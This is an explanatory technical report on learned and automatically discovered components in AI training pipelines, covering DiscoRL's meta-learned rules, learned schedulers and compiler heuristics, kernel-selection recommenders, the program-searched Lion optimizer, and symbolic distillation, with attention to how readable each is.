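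When the team also altered later predictions, the targets for earlier steps changed considerably. This resembles bootstrapping, a technique that people deliberately build into many hand-written rules, in which a later prediction helps correct an earlier one. Here it emerged from meta-training without being specified, much as momentum emerged in learned optimizers.

These findings describe what some of Disco57's predictions correlate with. They don't provide a formula for the targets, and nobody has worked out what each signal means. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls the update machinery of Disco103 an "uninspected black box" and tests one part of it, the slow memory.

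Luo used Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling object, and multiplied all its rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Agents played well across the whole range when the memory worked normally. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the agents played well only at factors of 1 and above.

Luo then gave new agents, whose rewards were scaled to 0.001, a memory from an agent trained at the opposite extreme. They scored about 0.53 out of 1 if the memory could keep changing and 0.02 if Luo restored the old memory after every update. With a memory from the right scale, they scored about 0.9 either way. All these runs used the same code and weights, so a reviewer of a rule like this would also need to know the contents of its memory.

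### Short code and a file of weights

Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) is the public release. It contains a small code package, written in JAX, and the weights of Disco103. One folder holds the discovered rule alongside two conventional ones, and a generic agent can use any of them through the same interface. In simplified, invented code, the difference looks like this:

```python
# Written rule
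advantage = observed_return - value_estimate
loss = -log(policy[action]) * advantage

# Discovered rule
targets = meta_network(recent_play, memory)
loss = distance(targets, agent_outputs)
```

The first version states the algorithm in a form people can read, but in the second, the decisions depend on the weights file, as they do in a trained data filter. According to *disco-103*, a converted copy of the file by the independent developer Asystemoffields, it contains 754,778 numbers in 42 arrays. At four bytes per number, that is about 3 megabytes, which is far smaller than most language models but still far too much for a person to work through.

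The release also includes code for meta-training a new rule. It supplies only two environments, both versions of Catch, so anyone wanting to recreate Disco103 would have to add the other environments and find the computing power.

Researchers can analyze written rules in ways that they cannot analyze a meta-network's file of numbers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) proves that several popular rules for language models, including GRPO, all increase some function of the probability of a correct answer when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed parts of GRPO one at a time. Training remained stable without the part that limits large policy changes, and a simplified rule beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks. Researchers can also remove numbers from a meta-network, but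 no single number corresponds to a purpose like "limit large policy changes".

### Tests by other researchers

Gaspard tried to meta-train a DiscoRL-style rule with little compute, using 16 games generated by random neural networks instead of human-designed games. A single run took about 616 GPU-hours. Gaspard compared the new rule, GREMLIN, with Disco103 and DQN, a well-known human-written rule, on six human-designed games. The scores are averages over five agents, each trained for 4 million steps.

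| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN improved on the untrained rule everywhere, so training on generated games can improve a rule, but it lost to DQN in all six games. More surprisingly, Disco103 lost to DQN in four, and its lead in Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. These results are consistent with those in *Nature*, because Gaspard's agents were small, received a list of numbers instead of images, and trained for a fiftieth of the 200 million steps in the published Atari tests. But they suggest that Disco103's advantage depends on conditions closer to those of its meta-training.

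Luo's experiments also give reason for caution. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch partway through training, Disco103 seemed to adapt better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared once DQN had a store of old experience the same size as Disco103's. All 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari version of Pong stayed close to the lowest possible score, though Luo suspects the configuration was to blame.

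The most favourable follow-up result comes from games with several learners. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained pairs of agents to cook together in a cramped kitchen, then gave them unfamiliar partners. With the new partners, agents trained with Disco103 averaged 9.96, and those trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, averaged 2.99. The MAPPO agents had scored 18.49 with their original partners, but they relied on habits that made them collide with new ones.

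### Language models

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and GRPO as the main frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning, and people wrote the rules for both. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) keeps most of GRPO's hand-written rule but uses a small neural network to define the penalty for moving too far from an earlier policy. It compares meta-trained versions of this network with randomly initialised ones.

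The closest thing to a language model trained with Disco103 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns to write digits in increasing order. It is a demonstration in *disco-torch*, Asystemoffields's version of the code for PyTorch, the library most language-model developers use. The transformer has about 141,000 weights, less than a fifth as many as the rule that trains it. The project page reports 86% strictly increasing on sequences of eight digits. This figure may count steps rather than whole sequences, because six of the seven steps in the page's sample (0, 1, 5, 6, 5, 7, 8, 9) rise, which is also 86%.

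No known published account describes using DiscoRL or a similar rule to train a useful language model, either in an experiment or in a developer's pipeline. Developers disclose too little to rule out private attempts. Using the released rule would take fairly little compute because its weights stay fixed, but it was learned from games with only a few possible actions, while a language model chooses each token from many thousands. Meta-training a rule directly on language models would require computing meta-gradients through updates to networks far larger than the game agents.

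## Where do trained models sit in schedulers, compilers and kernel libraries?

Schedulers, compilers and kernel libraries mostly decide where, when and how calculations run, whereas optimizers and learning rules change the target model's weights. (A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices.) Either a hand-written rule or a trained model can make these decisions.

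"Scheduler" can mean two things here. A cluster scheduler assigns work, such as a training run or a batch of documents to filter, to machines in a data center. A request scheduler decides which prompt a language-model server answers next. Development pipelines also need these servers, because the target model writes many answers during reinforcement learning. Neither kind of scheduler is related to an optimizer's learning-rate schedule.

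### Placing jobs on machines

A typical hand-written rule for a cluster is weighted fair scheduling, which gives each job a share of the machines according to its weight. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao et al., 2018) describes Decima, an attempt to learn a better rule. Each job consists of stages that depend on one another, so a program may have to finish counting words before it can sort them. One neural network processes the graph of stages and the state of the cluster, a second makes the scheduling decisions, and both are trained with reinforcement learning.

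*Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020), a survey, reports that the learned scheduler Decima cut average job completion time by at least 21% at ordinary load, compared with a tuned version of weighted fair scheduling. It also reports a 200% reduction at high load, which presumably means that jobs finished twice as fast, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. Mao and colleagues concluded that learning such scheduling policies was feasible. They had data from a production cluster at Alibaba, but this doesn't show that Decima ran in production, so it counts as a research result.

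Google took a different route for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, the processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. Borg ranks the machines that could take a job using a short scoring function, among other objectives. Google improved this function with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests pick out the promising versions. The *AlphaEvolve* paper prints the result, which is equivalent to

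$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the processing power the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and $m$ is the same ratio for memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has $c = m = 0.5$ and scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free has $c = 0.1$ and $m = 0.8$, and scores about −9. Borg would prefer the first machine, which would then have room for exactly one more such job. Placing the job on the second machine would leave 18 processors but only 2 gigabytes of memory free, so most of those processors would probably sit idle.

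An automated search found this formula, but it has no fitted weights, so anyone can review the code, calculate the result for a new job and see why it comes out as it does. The first two terms penalise tight fits. The last two are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so they penalise lopsided placements. A reader can also spot a possible bug, since a job that asked for no memory would make the function divide by zero, unless Borg rules out such requests elsewhere.

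AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing function and tested candidates in a simulator built from past workloads. Google then checked the best candidate on more recent data that the search had not used, and rolled it out to all its data centers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the new function had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google measured this itself, but the figure comes from live machines and agrees with the simulator's results.

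Google had also considered a deep reinforcement-learning policy, a neural network like Decima's. The *AlphaEvolve* paper says the formula was preferred because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities the paper treats as essential for a system that the whole company depends on. Its account of the scheduler includes no scores for the neural policy, so outsiders can't tell how much better the formula performed. Still, large developers rarely state in print that they chose code over a neural network partly because people could read it.

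### Ordering requests on a server

The simplest rule for a language-model server is to answer requests in the order they arrive. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes this as the default in systems like vLLM, a widely used server program. The rule is fair, but a request that needs a short answer can get stuck behind one that needs a very long answer. Handling the requests with the shortest answers first would reduce the average wait, but an answer's length is unknown until the model has written it, so the scheduler needs a prediction.

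Three requests might arrive almost together, in the order A, B, C, at a server that handles one request at a time. Their answers would take 10, 2 and 1 seconds.

| Situation | Order served | Finishing times (seconds) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction, arrival order | A, B, C | 10, 12, 13 | 11.7 |
| Every prediction puts the requests in the right order | C, B, A | 1, 3, 13 | 5.7 |
| The predictor confuses B and C | B, C, A | 2, 3, 13 | 6.0 |
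| The predictor takes C for the longest | B, A, C | 2, 12, 13 | 9.0 |
| The predictor takes A for the shortest | A, C, B | 10, 11, 13 | 11.3 |

Whatever the predictor does, the model receives the same three prompts and the server finishes them all after 13 seconds. Confusing two short requests has almost no effect. Mistaking the longest request for the shortest loses nearly all the benefit, and mistaking C for the longest makes its user wait 13 seconds for a one-second answer. The predicted lengths can be badly wrong without doing harm, as long as they put the requests in the right order.

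One scheduler described in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* estimates the length of an answer from the prompt, using a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model. Another uses a model with 125 million weights trained only to rank requests, because the scheduler uses only their order. *Jumping the Line* (2026) describes two schedulers, ELIS and TRAIL, that revise their estimates while the answer is being written. ELIS does this with a separate predictor, while TRAIL takes its first estimate from the internal state of the language model writing the answer.

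Revising an estimate helps most if the server can interrupt a request that turns out to be long, which TRAIL allows to a limited extent. But interrupting a request normally means throwing away the intermediate results the server has stored for that answer, as *Clairvoyant* (2026) explains. That paper is about small devices that handle one request at a time, where a mistake at the start delays every request behind it. It also warns that a BERT-type predictor can take up scarce memory and add a delay of up to 865 milliseconds. For request C in the example, a delay that long would nearly double the time the answer takes.

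*OUTLETS* (2026) compared length predictors on 1,914 requests whose answers averaged about 1,127 tokens. More accurate predictors generally lowered waiting times, with the largest gains on answers of 800 tokens or more. Once a predictor could reliably tell very short answers from long ones, extra accuracy might do little for the short ones. The paper's explanation matches the table above, since swapping two jobs of very different lengths adds far more waiting time than swapping two similar ones.

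Trained predictors for ordering requests appear in research, but it is unclear whether any large provider uses one. According to *Jumping the Line*, serving systems generally base their decisions on quantities they can observe, such as queue length, memory in use and the number of tokens generated so far.

### Cost models in compilers

A compiler for AI models can compile the same calculation in many correct ways, which can differ a lot in speed. XLA, the compiler behind JAX, has to decide which operations to fuse into a single kernel, which performs them in a row without sending intermediate results to slower memory. It also has to choose tile sizes. A chip's fastest memory is too small to hold a large matrix, so a kernel works through the matrix in pieces called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrix.

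Snider and Liang (2023), in *Operator Fusion in XLA*, studied the compiler's source code and found that it fused operations using patterns and conditions that experienced developers had set. They thought some of these conditions were too cautious, so the compiler missed chances to save time.

A learned cost model estimates a program's running time from a description of the program and a choice the compiler could make, so the compiler can compare many candidates without running them. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020) applies one to choices about fusion and tile sizes on TPUs.

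Suppose a cost model predicts 1.0 milliseconds for one tile size and 1.2 for another, but the true times are 1.3 and 1.2. The compiler picks the slower option, which still multiplies the matrices correctly but adds 0.1 milliseconds to each run of the kernel, or 100 seconds over a million runs. Engineers can avoid such mistakes by timing the options on the chip (autotuning), but this interrupts their work and they have to repeat it whenever the matrix shapes change.

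Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that picks tile sizes for an important kernel in the training of its Gemini models. The search measured real running times on TPUs for half of a collection of matrix shapes, and the team kept the other half for testing. According to the *AlphaEvolve* paper, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Together, these figures suggest that the kernel took up roughly a twentieth of the training time. Google deployed the rule, so it is a documented part of a leading developer's pipeline. But the rule is code rather than a trained cost model, so it counts as evidence for readable rules.

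### Learned inlining in LLVM

The clearest documented case of a neural network inside a compiler is in LLVM, which compiles ordinary software written in languages such as C++. When one function calls another, the compiler can replace the call with a copy of the called function's body, which is known as inlining. Inlining a function with only one caller usually makes the program smaller, because the compiler can delete both the call and the separate function, but inlining a long function everywhere it is called makes the program much bigger if it has fifty callers. Finding the exact best combination of choices for a whole program is too hard, so compilers rely on rules of thumb.

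Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, replaced LLVM's rule with a neural network when the aim is a small program. They trained versions of it with reinforcement learning and with evolution strategies, which VeLO's developers later used. The network made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's own size-saving setting did, and it still worked on the same software after months of changes to the code.

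The network takes numbers that describe the call and the two functions involved, such as how many places use each function, and outputs a yes or no on whether to inline the call. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026) examined a version with 38 inputs. LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it consults the network, so a bad answer can make the program larger or slower but not incorrect.

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe an MLGO network as the one "currently-used" there, about two years after it was trained. MLGO is therefore in real use, but its connection to the target model is indirect. LLVM compiles the software around AI models, along with browsers and search engines, and MLGO's inlining decisions don't affect what any model learns.

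The same team then searched for readable C++ code to replace the network. Over more than ten production programs, their best rule cut size by an average of 8.79% compared with LLVM's hand-written rule, and the network cut it by 8.52%. The new rule has 143 lines, while LLVM's has 2,115. Its main idea is to aggressively inline functions with a single caller, even though LLVM usually saves space by inlining less.

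The difference of 0.27 percentage points probably means little, since the network was older and had been trained on a less direct measure of size. But the near-tie is good evidence that a short program could express nearly everything in this network. Chen and colleagues warn that a rule for both size and speed, which is closer to what LLVM's 2,115 lines do, might not stay so short. Speed was harder to improve. A search that started from nothing ended with a rule whose compiled programs ran about 2.4% slower than those compiled with LLVM's rule. The search beat LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only after a newer language model continued from the best of those attempts.

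### What the kernel libraries document

Most developers don't write their own kernels for common operations. They call a library, which contains many kernels for the same operation and picks one for each call. Documentation for three widely used pieces of software confirms that a trained component is involved in this choice, though the components differ a good deal.

The most explicitly documented example is cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for multiplying matrices. NVIDIA explains in *Introducing Grouped GEMM APIs in cuBLAS and More Performance Updates* that a recommender system picks the kernel and its settings while the program runs. The company trained the recommender on actual timings from a large number of matrix problems. In NVIDIA's example, the recommender's choices reach 93% of the best available performance on average. NVIDIA warns that the recommender will miss a faster kernel for some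 problems, but a programmer can look for it by requesting a list of candidates and timing them.

If the whole Olmo 3 run had consisted of matrix multiplications at 93% of the best speed, perfect choices would have saved about 7% of its $2.75 million cost, or $190,000. The real figure would be lower, because training involves other work and the 93% is an average over NVIDIA's test problems, not Olmo's.

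*cudnn_graph Library* lists two main ways for cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, to choose how to run an operation. Mode A uses a decision tree, a series of simple tests such as "is the matrix wider than 512?" People can write such a tree by hand or fit it to data, so the description alone doesn't establish that mode A is learned. Mode B can use a neural network, which generalises better but takes 10 to 100 times as long to choose. The documentation lists the network as working only on x86 computers with an A100, a GPU from 2020, and not covering several types of operation. In all other cases, cuDNN falls back to mode A.

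PyTorch's *AutoHeuristic* describes a tool for making such rules. A developer runs benchmarks, the tool fits a decision tree to the timings, and a script turns the tree into code that ships with the compiler. PyTorch's developers have made rules this way for several operations, including a rule that decides whether to pad matrices with zeros before multiplying them. According to PyTorch's *autoheuristic.py*, the compiler uses a learned rule only if the user's settings name it, and otherwise makes a standard choice. Developers can also mark parts of a tree as unsafe, for example where its choice was twice as slow as the best one. The rule returns "unsure" in those parts, according to PyTorch's *train_decision.py*.

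The evidence for other libraries is thinner. AMD's *MIOpen Documentation* lists an "AI-based heuristic fallback" as a default in MIOpen, AMD's counterpart to cuDNN, but that phrase could describe many designs. NVIDIA also offers a separate tool that picks settings for matrix multiplication based on the problem's dimensions and the chip's characteristics, using what NVIDIA calls analytic heuristics. Picking kernels well therefore doesn't always require a trained model, even at a company that uses one elsewhere.

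### When the choice of kernel changes the numbers

Most of these components choose only among options that other code has already checked are acceptable. For example, LLVM checks that the inlining is legal, and Borg checks that the machine can run the job. A bad choice wastes time, memory or money. Filters and graders have no such check, so their mistakes, such as dropping news articles or rewarding gibberish, affect what the target model learns.

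The contrast is not quite complete, because two kernels for the same operation can give slightly different answers. Computers round after each calculation, so the order matters. A common 16-bit format can't represent 2,049, so the computer rounds it to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Kernels add up long lists of products in different orders, so their results often differ in the last digits.

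NVIDIA's *cuDNN 8.9.7 Developer Guide* notes that results from Tensor Cores, the special circuits for matrix arithmetic in NVIDIA's chips, are very close to those of ordinary arithmetic but not always identical, so the library used them only if the programmer opted in. Compilers cause similar differences. PyTorch developer ezyang (2025) warns that compiled PyTorch code doesn't match ordinary PyTorch bit for bit. The main cause is that fused operations skip some of the rounding to 16 bits that separate operations would perform.

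A learned component that picks a kernel or decides on fusion can therefore change the target model's weights, though the change may not matter. NVIDIA reports that in experiments with common models, Tensor Cores made a negligible difference to final accuracy and to the number of training steps needed. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because NVIDIA sells the chips and the experiments measured only overall accuracy and speed of learning. Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive, because a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

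Rounding differences are a much smaller worry than a filter's mistakes. A filter that drops news errs in the same direction over trillions of tokens, but nothing in the evidence suggests that a kernel's rounding favours any subject or style. A badly chosen low-precision kernel could still make training unstable, but engineers would have a fair chance of noticing that in the loss. They can also rule out such kernels in advance, because cuDNN's notes on its options flag steps like conversion to a less precise format, according to NVIDIA's *Graphs*.

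The more practical problem is reproducibility. Repeating a training run exactly requires the same library version as well as the same code, data and settings. If a library update includes a retrained recommender, the same call may select a different kernel, and the two runs will slowly diverge.

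## Can program search find readable training algorithms directly?

Google found its scheduling formula for Borg by searching over programs instead of training a network. Researchers have used the same approach, called program search, to find training algorithms. A computer generates many candidate programs, tests each one and keeps the best. The result is code, so a reader can at least see what it calculates.

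Much of this work goes back to AutoML-Zero (2020), which searched for entire machine-learning programs built from basic mathematical operations, though only on toy problems. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the search to optimizers for full-sized models. This search led to Lion (EvoLved Sign Momentum), an update rule that fits in six lines of code.

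### How the search worked

Each candidate program defined a single function that took the model's weights, their gradients, the learning rate and two variables stored from the previous step, and returned the change to the weights. Every line applied one of about 45 operations, such as addition, a square root or a weighted average, to constants or existing variables. The programs had no loops or if-statements, because these had not helped in early trials. AdamW also stores two variables, so no optimizer found this way could need more memory than AdamW.

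The search started with 1,000 programs based on AdamW. In each round it picked two at random, copied the better one, made a small random change (a mutation) to the copy, and discarded the oldest program. A mutation could insert a random line, delete a line, or alter one argument, for example by changing `update = m / sqrt_v` to `update = m / g` or multiplying a constant by a random factor.

The starting point mattered. When the team generated more than 2 million programs at random, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. Mutating only AdamW's constants did worse than the full search, even with four times as much computing, so the full search had found more than better constants.

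Scoring a candidate means training a model with it, so the team used small proxy tasks instead of full-size ones. These included a three-layer image classifier and a two-layer language model. A single chip could usually train either within 20 minutes.

Most new programs were never used to train a model. The software first checked each program for errors and computed a fingerprint of its calculation, which stays the same if only the variable names differ. If the fingerprint matched an earlier program's, the software reused the earlier program's score. Late in a search, about 89% of new programs were such repeats. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, about as many as its 100 chips could handle in three days.

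Including repeats, the search used about 3,000 TPU-days. VeLO's meta-training used roughly 40 times as much chip time, though the chips may not be comparable. But Celo2 needed far less, so program search doesn't always take less compute than meta-training.

A program that does well on a 20-minute proxy task may still fail on a real one, which can be more than 10,000 times larger. The team saw signs of this during the searches, when scores on the proxy kept rising while scores on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. The decline began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another, which produced the better optimizer. The team therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times the size of the proxy before they tried it on one 100 times the size.

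### From 21 lines to six

The search that led to the Lion optimizer produced a 21-line program. Removing the lines that did nothing, which software can do automatically, left 12. People then cut the program to six.

| Part of the evolved program | What happened to it | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that never affect the output | Deleted automatically | They can't change the result |
| A hyperbolic cosine stored for the next step | Deleted by hand | The next step overwrites it before using it |
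| $m$ divided by the square root of $m^2$ | Replaced with the sign of $m$ | Algebra |
| A limit on the gradient's size, then an arcsine | Deleted by hand | Quality did not drop without them |
| Two weighted averages, with factors 0.9 and 1.109 | Replaced with one, with factor 0.99 | Algebra, after rounding |

The last row is less exact than it looks. Writing $g$ for the gradient and $v$ for the stored average, the evolved program computes

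$$v_{\text{new}} = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,(0.1\,g + 0.9\,v) \approx 0.002\,g + 0.998\,v$$

Chen and colleagues rounded 1.109 to 1.1, which gives a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.998, so the average mostly reflects roughly the last hundred gradients rather than the last five hundred. The simplification therefore changed the algorithm as well as shortening it. Lion's published results still stand, because the team got them with the simplified version. Anyone can find the difference by working through the arithmetic by hand, which wouldn't be feasible for a change to VeLO's weights.

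With $\phi$ for a weight, $m$ for momentum, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, Lion is

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g$$
$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha\,(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda\phi)$$
$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\,g$$

Suppose the momentum is 0.2 and the new gradient is −1, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The mix $c$ is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08. Its sign is +1, so Lion lowers the weight by exactly the learning rate, ignoring weight decay. The latest gradient alone would have raised the weight, but the earlier gradients outweighed it. The new momentum is 0.198 − 0.01 = 0.188. If the gradient stayed at −1, Lion would change direction on the ninth step.

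Lion uses only the sign of the mix, so a mix of 8 would have produced the same step as 0.08. It therefore doesn't need Adam's second running average, and stores one extra number per weight instead of two.

### Lion's results in 2023 and since

The original results were strongest on images. A standard image classifier with 87 million weights reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, when trained with Lion, and 75.5% when trained with AdamW. The gap shrank to 0.65 points when the team also distorted and blended the training images, a common way to improve accuracy. On a larger private collection of images, Lion matched AdamW with as little as one-fifth of the computing.

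The language results were more mixed. Lion trained a model with 731 million weights up to twice as fast as AdamW on one academic dataset. But on a much larger dataset, models of up to 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with Adafactor, another hand-written optimizer. The Lion-trained models scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests, though text prediction is arguably the more reliable measure, according to the paper.

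Chen and colleagues also report that Google uses Lion in production, including to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. A leading developer has therefore trained a commercial model, though not a chatbot, with an update rule found by program search. No published account claims that a learned optimizer has been used this way.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to Lion. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each optimizer separately on language models with 130 million to 520 million weights. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as the models grew. They found that many published speedups came from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Copying settings from one optimizer to another also makes a comparison unfair, since Lion worked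 best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models and found that batch size matters a great deal. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise can easily flip the sign of a mix close to zero. With larger batches, Lion matched AdamW on a model with 124 million weights, and with a longer warm-up it outperformed AdamW. But Lion did poorly on a model with 720 million weights, even with batches of a million tokens.

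The harshest result comes from *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which compared 24 optimizers. The table shows five of them on a language model with 1 billion weights. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns give the memory and time that the optimizer itself uses.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Memory (GB) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 13.72 | 2.5 | 379.0 |
| RMNP (a cheaper rule that also works on whole matrices) | 13.87 | 2.5 | 16.9 |
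| AdamW | 14.48 | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| Adam with 8-bit storage | 14.53 | 2.5 | 42.4 |
| Lion | 17.02 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Lion was the fastest of the 24 optimizers but had the worst perplexity. The perplexity gap is probably exaggerated, because this part of the benchmark switched off weight decay for every optimizer, and Lion depends on it more than AdamW does. Even so, Lion's memory saving is no longer unusual, since Muon, RMNP and 8-bit Adam use about as much memory and had much better perplexity.

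These comparisons suggest that Lion is a usable, efficient optimizer but not a general improvement on AdamW for language models. People designed Muon and SOAP, the optimizers that have overtaken AdamW in large tests. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that both consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights. Lion's search could not have found Muon, because Muon uses matrix multiplication, which was not among the search's operations. A program search can only find programs that its language can express, and people wrote the language for Lion's search with optimizers like Adam in mind.

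### Language models as a source of new code

Random mutation usually breaks a program, and it changes only one line at a time. A language model can rewrite several lines together and draw on what it learned about existing optimizers from its training text. Newer searches give the model a task description and some earlier programs with their scores, and the model writes a new version. Ordinary software runs and scores each new program, and the better programs go into later prompts.

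DiscoPOP (2024) used this method to search for loss functions that train language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. AlphaEvolve, the system behind the Borg formula, applies the method to many kinds of program and keeps a population of candidates.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to the rules that DiscoRL expresses as a neural network. It argues that gradients can improve a network of fixed design but can't produce a training procedure with a different structure. A language model can write one, but no gradient shows how to change a program, so the only way to judge a candidate is to train agents with it from start to finish.

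*CliffSearch* (2026) shows how hard it is for a search for optimizers to beat a good starting point. It used Anthropic's Claude models to invent update rules for a small language model that learns to write Shakespeare letter by letter. Each test used three training runs of 10,000 steps. In one version of the workflow, the overall winner was still the Adam optimizer the search had started from. One candidate improved only because it fixed a bug in its parent program, so the system's automated reviewer did not count it as a new kind of optimizer. The paper also warns of overfitting in a related experiment with the same text. Results on so little data provide almost no evidence about large models.

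*OPTScientist* (2026) reports that language models that write code freely often produce programs that are "invalid, unstable, redundant, or difficult-to-interpret". To avoid this, its agents must build each optimizer from labelled modules, such as one for the direction of the step and one for its size. A compiler rejects many faulty combinations before any training. When the modules are too limiting, the system can cautiously add to the module language, which might have helped a search like Lion's find rules like Muon. The optimizer it found, RS-MR, combines three named mechanisms, which give a reader a starting point for understanding it.

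No known published account describes a large training run that used an update rule proposed by a language model. AlphaEvolve's rule for tile sizes sped up Gemini's training, but it was not an update rule.

### What a reader learns from the code

Lion's next step can be predicted from its code, but the code doesn't explain why such steps produce a good model. Chen and colleagues suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which may steer training towards solutions that work better on new data. One experiment fits this suggestion but doesn't prove it. An image classifier trained with Lion had a higher final training loss than one trained with AdamW (0.75 compared with 0.61) but was more accurate on new images.

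Lion was found by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee that it will settle on a solution. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) later proved that, under certain assumptions, Lion approaches a point where small permitted changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. Stochastic gradient descent has the same guarantee, so the proof can't explain why Lion beat AdamW on images.

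With weight decay $\lambda$, Lion in effect keeps every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, a limit that is easy to miss in the code. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and a weight has reached 10, an upward step adds the learning rate $\alpha$, and weight decay subtracts $\alpha \times 0.1 \times 10$, which is also $\alpha$, so the weight stops growing. A careful reader could have worked this out from the second line of the algorithm, but according to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), a study established it in 2024, a year after Lion appeared.

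*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) studies a wider family of rules modelled on Lion. It gives an idealised version in two short equations and says it is "not immediately obvious" why following them would minimise the intended quantity. The proof tracks a different quantity, constructed for the purpose. Even a two-line rule can therefore take expert work to understand, though the experts could start from an exact statement of it.

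Longer programs are harder to understand. Towards the end of the Lion searches, about 70% of the lines in a typical program did nothing. Software could remove these lines, but people had to recognise that a division by a square root amounted to a sign function, and the Lion team lists this manual work as a limitation of the method. Lion had only 12 lines left after the automatic removal, while the evolved inlining rule for LLVM has 143.

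People also miscopy short formulas. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in Lion, which would shorten its momentum's memory from about a hundred steps to about ten. A reader can catch the mistake by comparing three lines with the original.

Finished code doesn't show where it came from, either. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), itself a paper about automated search, lists Lion among optimizers that "have emerged from human insight", although Lion was found by program search. The paper's own search also arrived at sign-based updates, and the paper reports gains over Adam on image tasks.

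When a language model proposes the code, its reasons for choosing one design over another are as hard to inspect as the rest of its behaviour. The model can explain its choice, but the same weights produce the explanation, which may not give the real reason. A reviewer can still check what the program does without trusting the model, but it is much harder to judge what the search missed. If the model mostly proposes variations on Adam because Adam appears often in its training data, a reviewer can't tell that from the winning program.

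A program written by a language model at least runs without that opaque model, whereas VeLO uses its weights at every training step. The program's behaviour also won't change if the developer later replaces the language model.

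## Can a trained component be converted into a formula, and what is lost?

Program search takes a lot of compute because it has to train models to score its candidates. Symbolic distillation instead starts from a network that already works and fits a short formula to its behaviour. Researchers have tried this on learned optimizers and on parts of reinforcement-learning rules. So far it has worked well only for components with few inputs, or with inputs that hand-written code has already prepared.

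### From recordings to a formula

An engineer runs the network and records a few thousand of its inputs and outputs. A symbolic regression program then looks for a formula that computes the outputs from the inputs. Like the search that found Lion, it makes random changes to candidate formulas and keeps the best ones, but scoring a candidate takes only arithmetic on the recordings.

The program returns the best formula it found at each length. Longer formulas often fit better but are harder to read, so someone has to choose between them. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 if the formula reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average output.

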